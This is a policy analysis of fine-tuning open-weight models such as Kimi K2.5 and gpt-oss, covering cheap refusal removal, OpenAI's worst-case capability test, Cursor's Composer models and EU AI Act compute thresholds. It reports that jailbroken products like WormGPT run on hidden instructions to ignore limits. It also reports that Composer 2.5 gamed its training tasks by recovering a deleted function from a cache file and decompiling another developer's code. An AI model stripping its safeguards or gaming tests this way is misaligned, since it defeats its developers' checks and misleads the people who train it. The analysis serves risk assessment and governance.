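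This is a real advance, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still contrasts it with the several hundred steps of other methods. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning K2.5 on the same number of tokens would cost between $110 and $160 at the prices given earlier. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering holds against a cheap attack, but their tests don't show whether it holds against one costing a hundred times as much. Casper and colleagues doubt whether anyone can yet build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, and they leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data might be one.

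Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. The effect grew with model size across two orders of magnitude. For the largest models, filtering caused a 7,000-fold slowdown in compute, meaning roughly that a filtered model had as much medical knowledge as an ordinary one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. This factor applies to pre-training, and restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning the finished model would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much compute.

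Other results on filtering training data are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left sensitive data out of its training. Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing ability, and some was already present in the model's internal representations beforehand. OpenAI halved the text from several biology-related sources when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, and found no substantial effect on their biology knowledge. This may be entirely because halving the text is a much weaker step than removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for entire fields of science, depending on the details, but fails for simple tendencies such as toxicity.

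Cybersecurity knowledge is harder still to remove, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro fits that pattern, since it still solves most of a hard security test even though Moonshot removed cybersecurity data.

A filtered model can also use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Some post-training defences prevented this, but none of the defences or combinations they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They note, however, that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it.

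Only the original developer can filter the pre-training data, and only before pre-training starts. Filtering can't change the versions of K2.5 and K3 that people have already downloaded.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The hypothetical attacker had technical skill, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar GPU budget, but could not train such a model from scratch. At the median price of late 2026, a million dollars buys about 255,000 H100-hours, six times what DeepSeek used for R1.

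The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. With only minor changes to the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero and scores on a general science test held up. The team then tried to add ability with the reinforcement learning methods OpenAI used for its own reasoning models. For biology, the model practised with a web browser on questions from public and internal collections, including a set aimed at its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cyber security, it practised in a working computer environment on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles where the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

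Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how that biologists rarely write down, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite training aimed at that task.

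Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance in cyber security. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on good approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already been trained extensively in such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that further training on security puzzles added little. They also tried supervised training and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none gained more than four percentage points.

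OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI released the original model.

OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, so the results call for some caution, although the test was more demanding than an outsider could have expected. The team did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so their worst case is unknown, and the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look worse relative to them than it is. The limits of the team's fine-tuning matter more. Its training data was small and patchy, its tools were simple, and it did not try further pre-training on the documents that had been filtered out. Wallace and colleagues list all of these as reasons they may not have reached the model's full capability.

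The result also depends on the models used. gpt-oss-120b has about a twenty-fourth of K3's parameters, and o3 dates from early 2025. The evaluation of K2.5 found its capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both newer than o3, and K3 is newer still. If a model is already close to a dangerous level of capability, a small gain could push it past that level, and removing its refusals exposes much more than it would in a weaker model. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could together reach High even if each added very little.

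Repeating the study on a trillion-parameter model would therefore be very useful. When Casper and colleagues published in March 2026, they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. The K2.5 evaluation fills part of the gap, but outsiders did it after the weights were public, and the $500 run targeted refusals.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

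Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

The argument turns on what happens when a model gets many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

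1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. On a test that allows one try per problem, the same model would seem almost unable to solve such problems.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared how many problems models could solve before and after reinforcement learning, given one try per problem or many. With one try, the trained models solved far more. With many tries, often in the hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more than the trained ones. To see how this can happen, suppose the original model has a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try, while the trained model has a 60 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. On a single try, the trained model solves 30 per cent of the problems on average and the original solves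 1 per cent. Over 256 tries, the trained model solves 50 per cent and the original about 92 per cent. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly concentrated the models on solutions they could already produce, and that they had stopped producing some others. Training on answers written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

One objection is that a model given enough tries can guess the right number by luck. Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, counted a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were right, and on that measure the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones however many tries both got. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They checked some of the original models' solutions to hard problems by hand and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern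 in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests.

The other objection is that the training in these comparisons was too short. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it got, and the improvement grew with longer training. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On mathematics problems that the original model already did well, the gains sometimes shrank or disappeared when both models got many attempts.

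These findings can be reconciled. Short runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly make a model more reliable, while long runs on unfamiliar ones can probably teach it something new. But Liu and colleagues used a very small model, which had more to learn than K3 does, so it is hard to say how long a run on K3 would have to be to do the same.

The difference may matter less for risk than for theory. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task 82 per cent of the time, even though no single step is new. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cyber model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures. An intruder trying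 to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not, and would gain a lot from a model that succeeds on the first or second try.

### How the effects grow with compute

The five- to twentyfold figure that Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pre-training comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues of cheap ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect, so a method that lifts a model to the score of one trained with ten times the compute has a gain of ten. Most of the methods had gains above five and some above twenty, usually for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

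That estimate is dated because the models it covered had received little post-training, which left room for easy gains. Developers now make most of those gains themselves before release. R1-Zero started from a model without such training and improved enormously, while gpt-oss had already received a great deal of it and barely improved at cyber security. Someone modifying a model today should expect a result closer to that of gpt-oss unless they have data or tasks that the developer lacked, as Cursor did when it trained Composer 2 from K2.5 and substantially improved its coding.

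Gains of that kind do grow with compute. Larger gains from reinforcement learning need more attempts on more varied tasks, and teaching a model a field it hardly knows takes a large body of text and usually continued pre-training. The amount of compute doesn't reliably predict the gain in either case, and poor data can waste any amount of it. Still, an organisation that wants to raise a very large model's ability well beyond its released level will probably need a run that takes weeks on hundreds of GPUs, which somebody might notice.

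Removing refusals needs almost no compute by comparison. The $500 the tester spent on K2.5 buys about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and the European threshold is about 50,000 times higher. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also catch a large share of ordinary fine-tuning. The capabilities such a run releases depend almost entirely on what the developer put into the model, so it is much better to control this risk when the developer tests the model and decides whether to publish the weights than during the run itself.

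## Who could carry out such a run

To fine-tune a very large model, an organisation needs the model's weights, enough AI chips to hold and train it, engineers who can work at that scale, and data or tasks to train it on. Weights have become the easiest of the four to get, and anyone with money can usually rent chips. Good engineers and good data or tasks are much scarcer.

The scarce resources matter when somebody wants to make a model substantially more capable, because that takes a long run and tasks the original developer hadn't used. They hardly matter for the cheapest runs, such as the $500 one that removed most of K2.5's refusals.

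### Weights

Anyone with an internet connection can lawfully download K2.5 or K3, which are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

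The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber security in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It may also be longer on tests with unpublished questions, since developers can't prepare a model for those. But the lag may have shrunk since the four-month estimate, which predates K3. According to The Wire China, K3 took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web design code within a day of its launch. One leaderboard is weak evidence, though, and Moonshot itself still ranked K3 behind Fable 5 overall.

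The supply of new open models depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese. The Wire China argues that Beijing may now need to limit open releases, although President Xi was still encouraging them in July. A limit would slow anyone who wanted the newest weights but would not affect copies already in circulation.

Theft is the other way to get weights, and the only way to get a closed model's weights without its developer's consent. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data centre. They concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would take years of much heavier investment. Less capable actors have sometimes obtained weights through leaks. Somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with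 approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

For most actors, though, stealing weights only saves time. After an average wait of four months, they can download a model about as good as today's best closed one. Criminals would rarely find those months worth the effort of breaking into a leading laboratory. A state in a military crisis might, especially in cyber security, where the wait is longer.

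### Chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. With a six-month delay, the estimate falls to 12 million. The five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half of the total, which leaves at least 6 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Full fine-tuning of K3 needs 560 H100s, or about one in 11,000 of those 6 million.

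Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of these companies rent chips to others, so an organisation can carry out a large run without owning any. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use.

However, customers are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. A customer who wants 208 linked GPUs for a month needs far fewer chips and may have to wait or pay more, but should still be able to get them.

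### Engineers and training material

Epoch AI argues that even OpenAI, despite its funding, found post-training hard to scale up quickly, because each increase takes a lot of testing and high-quality data takes time to design and collect. This helps to explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to release something soon.

An outsider faces the same difficulty with fewer people and less experience of the model. Published recipes and free training programs help a great deal, but the team still needs several thousand realistic tasks with reliable scoring, and it has to work out for itself why a run has started to go wrong partway through.

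The table compares the four classes of actor. It describes a long run intended to add ability, and there are exceptions in every row.

| Actor | Weights | Chips | Engineers | Data and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Their own, and any open model | Plentiful | Already employed | Plentiful in many fields |
| Other technology firms | Open models | Rentable | Scarce, but firms can hire or contract | Often good in the firm's own field |
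| States and militaries | Open models; theft for the most capable states | Varies greatly by country | Scarce inside government | Unique records, often secret and hard to use |
| Well-funded criminal groups | Open models and leaked ones | Affordable, but hard to rent unnoticed in bulk | Very scarce | Stolen data, few well-designed tasks |

### Laboratories, states and criminals

The largest laboratories could easily afford any of the runs described so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025. The median estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with wide margins of error. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends the price of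 a trillion-token run on K2.5 about every seven minutes. Laboratories are also the only actors that can routinely fine-tune models better than any the public can download.

China's government could presumably call on the country's technology companies, which have less compute than their American rivals but far more than a fine-tuning run requires. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has the equivalent of a million H100s, as SpaceX's partner Cursor says, Horinger has the equivalent of roughly 70,000, about 125 times what full fine-tuning of K3 needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* may understate China's national total because it leaves out smuggled chips.

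A smaller country could rent the computing power it needs for one or two million dollars, which is little for a defence budget. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than money. A military usually can't put classified records on an ordinary commercial cloud, so training a model on them requires chips on a secure network and engineers with security clearance, who can earn far more at an AI laboratory. Many ministries would probably hire a contractor, and a contractor with commercial customers already has most of the skills.

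Well-funded criminal groups could also pay for the chips. In 2024 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis and others reported a single ransom payment of about $75 million, at least forty times the rental cost of a trillion-token run on K3. But a group would have to find people who can train a trillion-parameter model and are willing to work for criminals. It would also have to keep a large cluster running for a month under an identity that the provider accepts.

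Most criminals have little reason to attempt such a run. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums in 2023, claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters, using data about malware. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that two later products of that name ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with hidden instructions to ignore the usual limits, so their sellers may have done little or no training. A criminal group that wants an open model without refusals can download one that a hobbyist has already modified. A long run would make sense only for a group with a specific, profitable task that existing models do badly.

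### Military fine-tuning of open models

The clearest confirmed cases involve much smaller models than K2.5. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a model Chinese researchers had described in a paper that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for dialogue and question answering on military subjects. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised.

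The paper and its authors' affiliations establish that people working for the Chinese military fine-tuned an American open model to make ChatBIT. Other statements about ChatBIT are unverified. The researchers said that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put the model into service.

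In the same month, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had trained on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Defense Department policy. The model was meant for government users on restricted networks. Meta had just opened its models to American national security agencies, so the project was authorised. Scale AI's announcement confirms that the model exists, but the company's statements about its usefulness are a vendor's claims.

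Allegations about newer Chinese models are harder to assess. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the military trained DeepSeek's models further, since support could mean access to an ordinary chatbot.

ChatBIT also shows that a military project may need little compute. Reuters reported that its training data consisted of about 100,000 military dialogue records. Assuming 500 tokens per record, training a 13-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take less than three H100-hours. Full fine-tuning would fit in the memory of three GPUs. The ChatBIT and Defense Llama cases are good evidence that militaries want models trained on their own material, but they give little indication of whether a defence ministry could manage a long reinforcement learning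 run on a trillion-parameter model.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor, a commercial company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has done that and described its methods at length. In March 2026 it had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). It was selling access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while competing with both companies, so it had a strong reason to want its own model. On 19 March it released Composer 2, a model for programming only.

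Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor chose it after testing several models on their programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state. Cursor also considered the models' speed and running cost.

The first stage was continued pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. It then trained for a shorter period on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, so the model could work with large projects, and finished with a brief round of supervised training on coding tasks. Cursor used Nvidia B300s and did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which is faster than 16-bit.

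To test whether this stage was worth the money, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by the same supervised and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code scored higher after reinforcement learning.

In the second stage, Cursor used reinforcement learning to train all of the model's weights. Composer 2 attempted programming tasks in copies of Cursor's editor, with the same tools customers use, and the training procedure compared several attempts at each task. Cursor never trained on the same task twice. It gave the model harder tasks as the run went on and penalised long answers, most heavily on easy requests.

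Long tasks produce more text than the model can process at once, so Cursor trained Composer to stop and summarise its work whenever it neared that limit. VentureBeat puts these summaries at about 1,000 tokens each. The model was rewarded for a summary if the whole attempt succeeded, so it learned what to keep. In one demonstration, it got the 1993 game Doom to compile for an unusual processor after 170 turns, summarising its work repeatedly.

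This took a great deal of equipment besides the training cluster. *A technical report on Composer 2* mentions hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments. The training job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the model's attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes even though the model has a trillion parameters. The clusters that generated attempts needed no direct connection to the one that trained the model. An organisation without a single huge data centre could use the same arrangement if it had engineers able to build it.

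The results depend a lot on the test. In the table, bracketed figures are Moonshot's own scores for K2.5, and the other K2.5 scores come from Cursor's tests. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing company.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder) | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 69.3 |
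| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | – | 48 | 62 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, as one would expect from a model trained in Cursor's editor on similar work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, the gain over K2.5 is 8.6 points using Cursor's score for K2.5 and less than one point using Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the gain is clear with either score.

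Cursor's results also offer evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds ability, which is disputed. Composer 2's average score rose during training, and so did its score when only the best of several attempts counted. This supports the view that long runs teach a model something new, but the results come from the developer, and the test tasks were close to the ones Composer 2 trained on.

Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same K2.5 weights. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained this version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program that came with tests. The model then had to reimplement the feature, and the tests scored its attempt.

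Making so many tasks also caused problems. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's description from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of another developer's software. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. A less experienced team might have seen only rising scores and concluded that the training was going well.

Cursor also uses real users' reactions as a training signal, which few rivals could copy. Cursor says this lets it release an improved version several times a day. An organisation with the same weights and GPUs, but no customers writing software in its product, would have to find a substitute for this signal.

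An independent test supports the claim that Composer 2.5 is a strong model. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) ranked it third among coding agents, with 62 points against 66 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. The standard version cost $0.07 per task, while those two cost more than $4. Most of the 14-point gain over Composer 2 came from one of the index's three tests, a set of hard software repairs, where the extra training raised the score from 12 to 47 per cent. The other two scores rose by only two and three points.

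### How the base model became known

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had routed the editor's traffic through a program on his computer and seen that the editor was requesting a model whose name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon blocked it again. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is more detailed and probably better, though Moonshot's staff may have looked into it too.

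Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the announcement should have named Kimi. VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The project was therefore lawful and had Moonshot's approval. It shows what a company that had never pre-trained a leading model could do with another developer's model.

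### How much compute Cursor used

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 per cent. Combining these shares with an estimate of K2.5's training compute gives a rough number of operations.

Kimi K2's pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-times rule. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, bringing the total to about 6 × 10²⁴. If that is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor's part was three times as much, or 1.8 × 10²⁵. For Composer 2.5, where the share is 15 per cent, the same method gives 6 × 10²⁴ × 85 / 15, or 3.4 × 10²⁵. According to Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart divides that 15 per cent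 equally between K2 and K2.5. This is a weak source, but an equal split fits the two token counts.

Both results exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even without the base model's compute. They are also about three and six times the base model's compute, while the European Commission's indicative test for treating a modifier as a provider is one third of that compute. Cursor's work on Composer 2 used roughly 90 times as much compute as a trillion-token run on K2.5.

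The figure for Composer 2, 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is at least physically possible. At 40 per cent of rated speed, that many operations take 12.5 million H100-hours. Moonshot released K2.5 about seven weeks before Composer 2 came out, so unless Cursor had the weights earlier, it would have needed about 10,000 H100s running continuously. B300s are more than twice as fast as H100s, and faster still in 8-bit arithmetic, so a few thousand of them might have been enough. Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, could afford to rent that many.

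At the H100 prices given earlier, the same hours cost between $34 million and $49 million. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, estimates that Cursor spent $26 million or $35 million. It gives two figures because Sanger described the training as a "4x scale-up", which may or may not include the base model's compute. If it doesn't, Cursor's own training took four times the base model's compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Synopticon's estimate and the one based on H100 prices both start from what Cursor said about its compute relative to K2.5's, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the ratio is correct.

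That ratio is uncertain mainly because Cursor's "compute" may include experiments and failed runs as well as the final run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, and found a similar pattern at other laboratories. If Cursor counted its own experiments but only Moonshot's final run, Cursor's share would look larger than it was. Reports also differ on what Robinson was describing, since The Decoder writes that a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base.

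The estimate also depends heavily on whether Cursor compared operations, GPU-hours or money. Reinforcement learning uses more GPU-hours per operation than supervised training because generating text is slow. In the earlier example of a reinforcement learning run on K2.5, the GPUs performed a little over a third as many operations as they would have in supervised training over the same time. If Cursor counted GPU-hours and its whole run had been like that one, its training for Composer 2 would have taken about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold. The true figure is probably higher, since Cursor also did a good deal of continued pre-training. But even the low estimate is about as much compute as Moonshot used to make K2.5.

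## Which runs the law requires anyone to report

Cursor used an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Composer 2.5. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold and about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company's duty to report a run of that size also depends on whether the law adds the base model's compute, which kinds of computation it counts and what the company does with the finished model. None of these laws requires a company to report a run just because it is fine-tuning.

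### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers can be based outside the EU, for example in Beijing or San Francisco.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed account of how the Act applies to fine-tuning. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and will base its decisions on the guidelines.

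The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider doesn't have to tell the Commission about a training run, although the Commission can request the documentation.

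The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts, so a notification can be due long before the model exists. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

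The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training adds to the model's total compute. Moonshot's extra post-training for K3.1 Pro therefore counts together with the original training of K3. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about twice that, so K3 very probably crossed the threshold.

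### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third of the original model's training compute.

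K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold for anyone modifying it is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A company could train K2.5 on 10 trillion more tokens, for roughly $4 million to $5 million in rented compute, and stay below that threshold. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had $1 million for GPUs, enough for only about a fifth to a quarter of such a run.

Two companies that use the same amount of compute can have different duties. A company that used 1.9 × 10²³ operations to train a small model of its own would exceed the 10²³ threshold and become a provider. A company that used the same amount to fine-tune K2.5 on a trillion tokens would have a far more capable model but no duties under the one-third rule.

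The difference grows with the size of the base model. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the modifier's threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵. A modifier could therefore use three times the compute that obliges an original developer to notify the Commission and still fall below the modifier's threshold. The original developer would have its own duties but might never hear of the modification.

A modifier often can't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't reasonably estimate the amount either, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² if it isn't. This fallback is a hundred times stricter for modifiers of the less capable kind of model. If nobody could estimate K2.5's compute and the Commission did not class it as a systemic-risk model, the trillion-token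 run would exceed the fallback cutoff nearly sixfold and make the modifier a provider. Moonshot has published enough to allow an estimate, so the ordinary rule applies and the run falls well below its cutoff.

A company can also become a model's provider regardless of how much compute it uses to train the model. The Commission regards it as the provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model, and the company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway.

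The Commission has described the one-third line in two slightly different ways. The guidelines treat it as an indication, so a smaller run could in principle still make the modifier a provider if it significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals might well do that. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who relied on the FAQ would feel safe below the line, and the Commission would find it hard to fine them.

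### Which operations count

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights counts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and for models that do, the Commission uses a cumulative total of all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

The computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, counts toward this cumulative total unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer must also include examples it discards, so if it generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

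The guidelines' counting rules don't mention reinforcement learning by name. The most natural reading is that the model's attempts are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts towards the cumulative total, even for attempts that the model learned nothing from. Under the narrower definition, this compute probably doesn't count, because generating an attempt doesn't change any weights.

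Under both definitions, reinforcement learning counts as little compute relative to its cost. In the earlier example, where K2.5 generated 1.6 billion tokens of attempts, generation took almost three quarters of the GPU-hours but only a quarter of the operations. A company therefore stays further below any threshold if it spends a fixed budget on reinforcement learning rather than supervised training.

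Developers can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research that only adds to the staff's knowledge. They can also omit the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts, and of parent models, whose outputs are used to train a new model in distillation. Read literally, the exception for parent models would let Moonshot omit the training of all nine of K3's teacher models, even though they contributed to K3's abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that everything contributing to capability counts.

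An operation counts the same at any precision, so using 8-bit arithmetic would not lower Cursor's count. The compute estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission offers the six-times formula as a shortcut, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Anyone modifying K3 who put its 2.8 trillion total parameters into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 27.

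### Composer 2.5 under the European rules

Cursor used 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Composer 2.5, about 17 times the compute at which a company that modifies K2.5 becomes a provider. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from, which brings Composer 2.5's total to about 4 × 10²⁵. On these figures, Cursor would have to notify the Commission if it offers the model in the EU.

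That conclusion holds despite most of the uncertainty in the estimate. If Cursor measured its share in GPU-hours and did only reinforcement learning, its part falls to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, still above the threshold. The conclusion would probably change only if most of Cursor's reported compute went to experiments, which don't count.

Cursor could also argue that Composer 2.5 is not a general-purpose model, but the argument would probably fail. It has some basis, because Cursor trained Composer only for programming. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, regardless of their compute. But the Commission counts code as text, and a model that reads instructions, plans long projects and operates a computer can do much more than a chess program.

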